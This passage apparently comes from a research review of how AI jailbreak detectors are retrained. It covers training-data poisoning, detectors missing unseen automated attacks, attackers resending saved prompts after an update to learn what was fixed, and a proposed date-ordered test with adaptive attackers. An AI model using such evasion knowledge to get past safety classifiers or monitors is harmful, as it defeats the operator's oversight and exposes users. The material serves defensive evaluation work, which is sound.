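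Poisoning would probably show up as a sudden change in the classifier's verdicts on one narrow subject. To trace it, the operator needs a record of where each training example came from and a test set that outside reports can't change. The operator could check its defences by submitting false reports and counting how many reach the training data.

A refreshed classifier may learn only surface features of the attacks it has seen. GuardrailAgent caught every attack that used certain fixed templates, but only 70% to 91% of attacks from two methods that repeatedly rewrite the prompt. The weekly retrained detector did far worse on two kinds of automated attack that were missing from its training data, catching 9% of one and 12% of the other.

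For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that tests what a prompt does. If a prompt has produced a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the request inside it with ten known harmful ones and checks whether a chatbot answers those too. It caught 40% and 59% of the same automated attacks. Because it works only after an answer exists, this kind of monitor is better suited to finding missed attacks for the next refresh than to blocking them.

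Finally, attackers can learn from an update what the operator has fixed. If the spam filter's operator had deployed the version with a weight of 2 for "click", the verdict would have changed for just one of the 16 kinds of message, the one with only "free" and "click". Anyone who sent all 16 before and after the update would know which spam the operator had noticed. People who attack chatbots can do the same by resending saved prompts after an update, and they can learn how much it fixed from the variants that still work.

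None of these studies measured this leak. An operator might detect it by checking the logs for accounts that resend old prompts soon after each release. Releasing several repairs together would make it harder to match a change to an attack, but would also leave the gaps open longer.

### A test by date, with a new search after each update

A fixed set of old attacks can't show whether a refresh loop keeps up with people who adapt. A better test follows the calendar and lets attackers respond:

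1. Group known attacks into families by how they work, and date each family by its first appearance.
2. Choose a cutoff date. Nothing later may influence the training data, the generated examples or the thresholds. The base model's own training data should also end before the cutoff.
3. Run the loop forward one period at a time. Before each update, measure how many attacks from the next period's new families the current version catches.
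4. After each update, test the new version on all earlier families and on fresh harmless prompts, including some in the style of the latest attacks.
5. Give attackers who know the design a fixed budget of queries and hours to search for new gaps in the updated version. Record how long they take and how often they succeed.
6. Repeat the search against a classifier that nobody has refreshed, to see how much difference the loop makes.

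The loop passes if attackers need more and more effort with each update while false positives stay within a limit set in advance and old attacks stay blocked. The operator of the spam filter might get these (invented) results:

| Version | Known spam caught | Next month's new spam caught | Tries a tester needs to get a message through (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 96% | 45% | 40 |
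| February | 97% | 47% | 38 |
| March | 98% | 46% | 41 |

The filter catches more known spam every month, but a spammer needs about as many tries to get a new message past it in March as in January, so refreshing the training data has not made the filter harder to evade.

No published system appears to have passed it, and each of these studies covers only part of it:

| Study | Follows real dates | Tests unseen attack families | New search after updates |
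| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Piet and colleagues | Yes, for ten months of 2023 | Yes, two, with fixed prompts | No |
| Peng and colleagues | No | No, only altered versions of known attacks | No |
| Ming and colleagues | Yes, in order of arrival | Yes, by scoring each version on later threats | No |
| Yang and colleagues | No | Yes, before each type's updates | No |
| *DARWIN* | No | Yes, with fixed prompts | Yes, by an automated attacker |
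| Chang and colleagues | No | No | No, only limited adaptive attacks on a finished system |

Piet and colleagues keep most closely to the order in which jailbreaks appeared, but their test is easier than it looks. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks reuse just 76 templates with different harmful requests. Their detector is also built on Llama 3.2, a 2024 model whose original training data may have included jailbreaks from 2023. They also assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

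*DARWIN* comes closest to testing the renewed search. Its tests between versions, described in the previous section, let the attacker adapt its prompts over up to 60 queries per request, and newer attackers kept finding gaps. In a separate test with attack families excluded from training, the attack success rate fell from 54% against an early guard to 26% against the final one. The prompts in that test were fixed, so an attacker who could adapt them would probably have done better.

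Sangfor could already run most of the full test. It has threats in order of arrival and a series of model versions to compare, but it mainly lacks a team of attackers who search again after every release.
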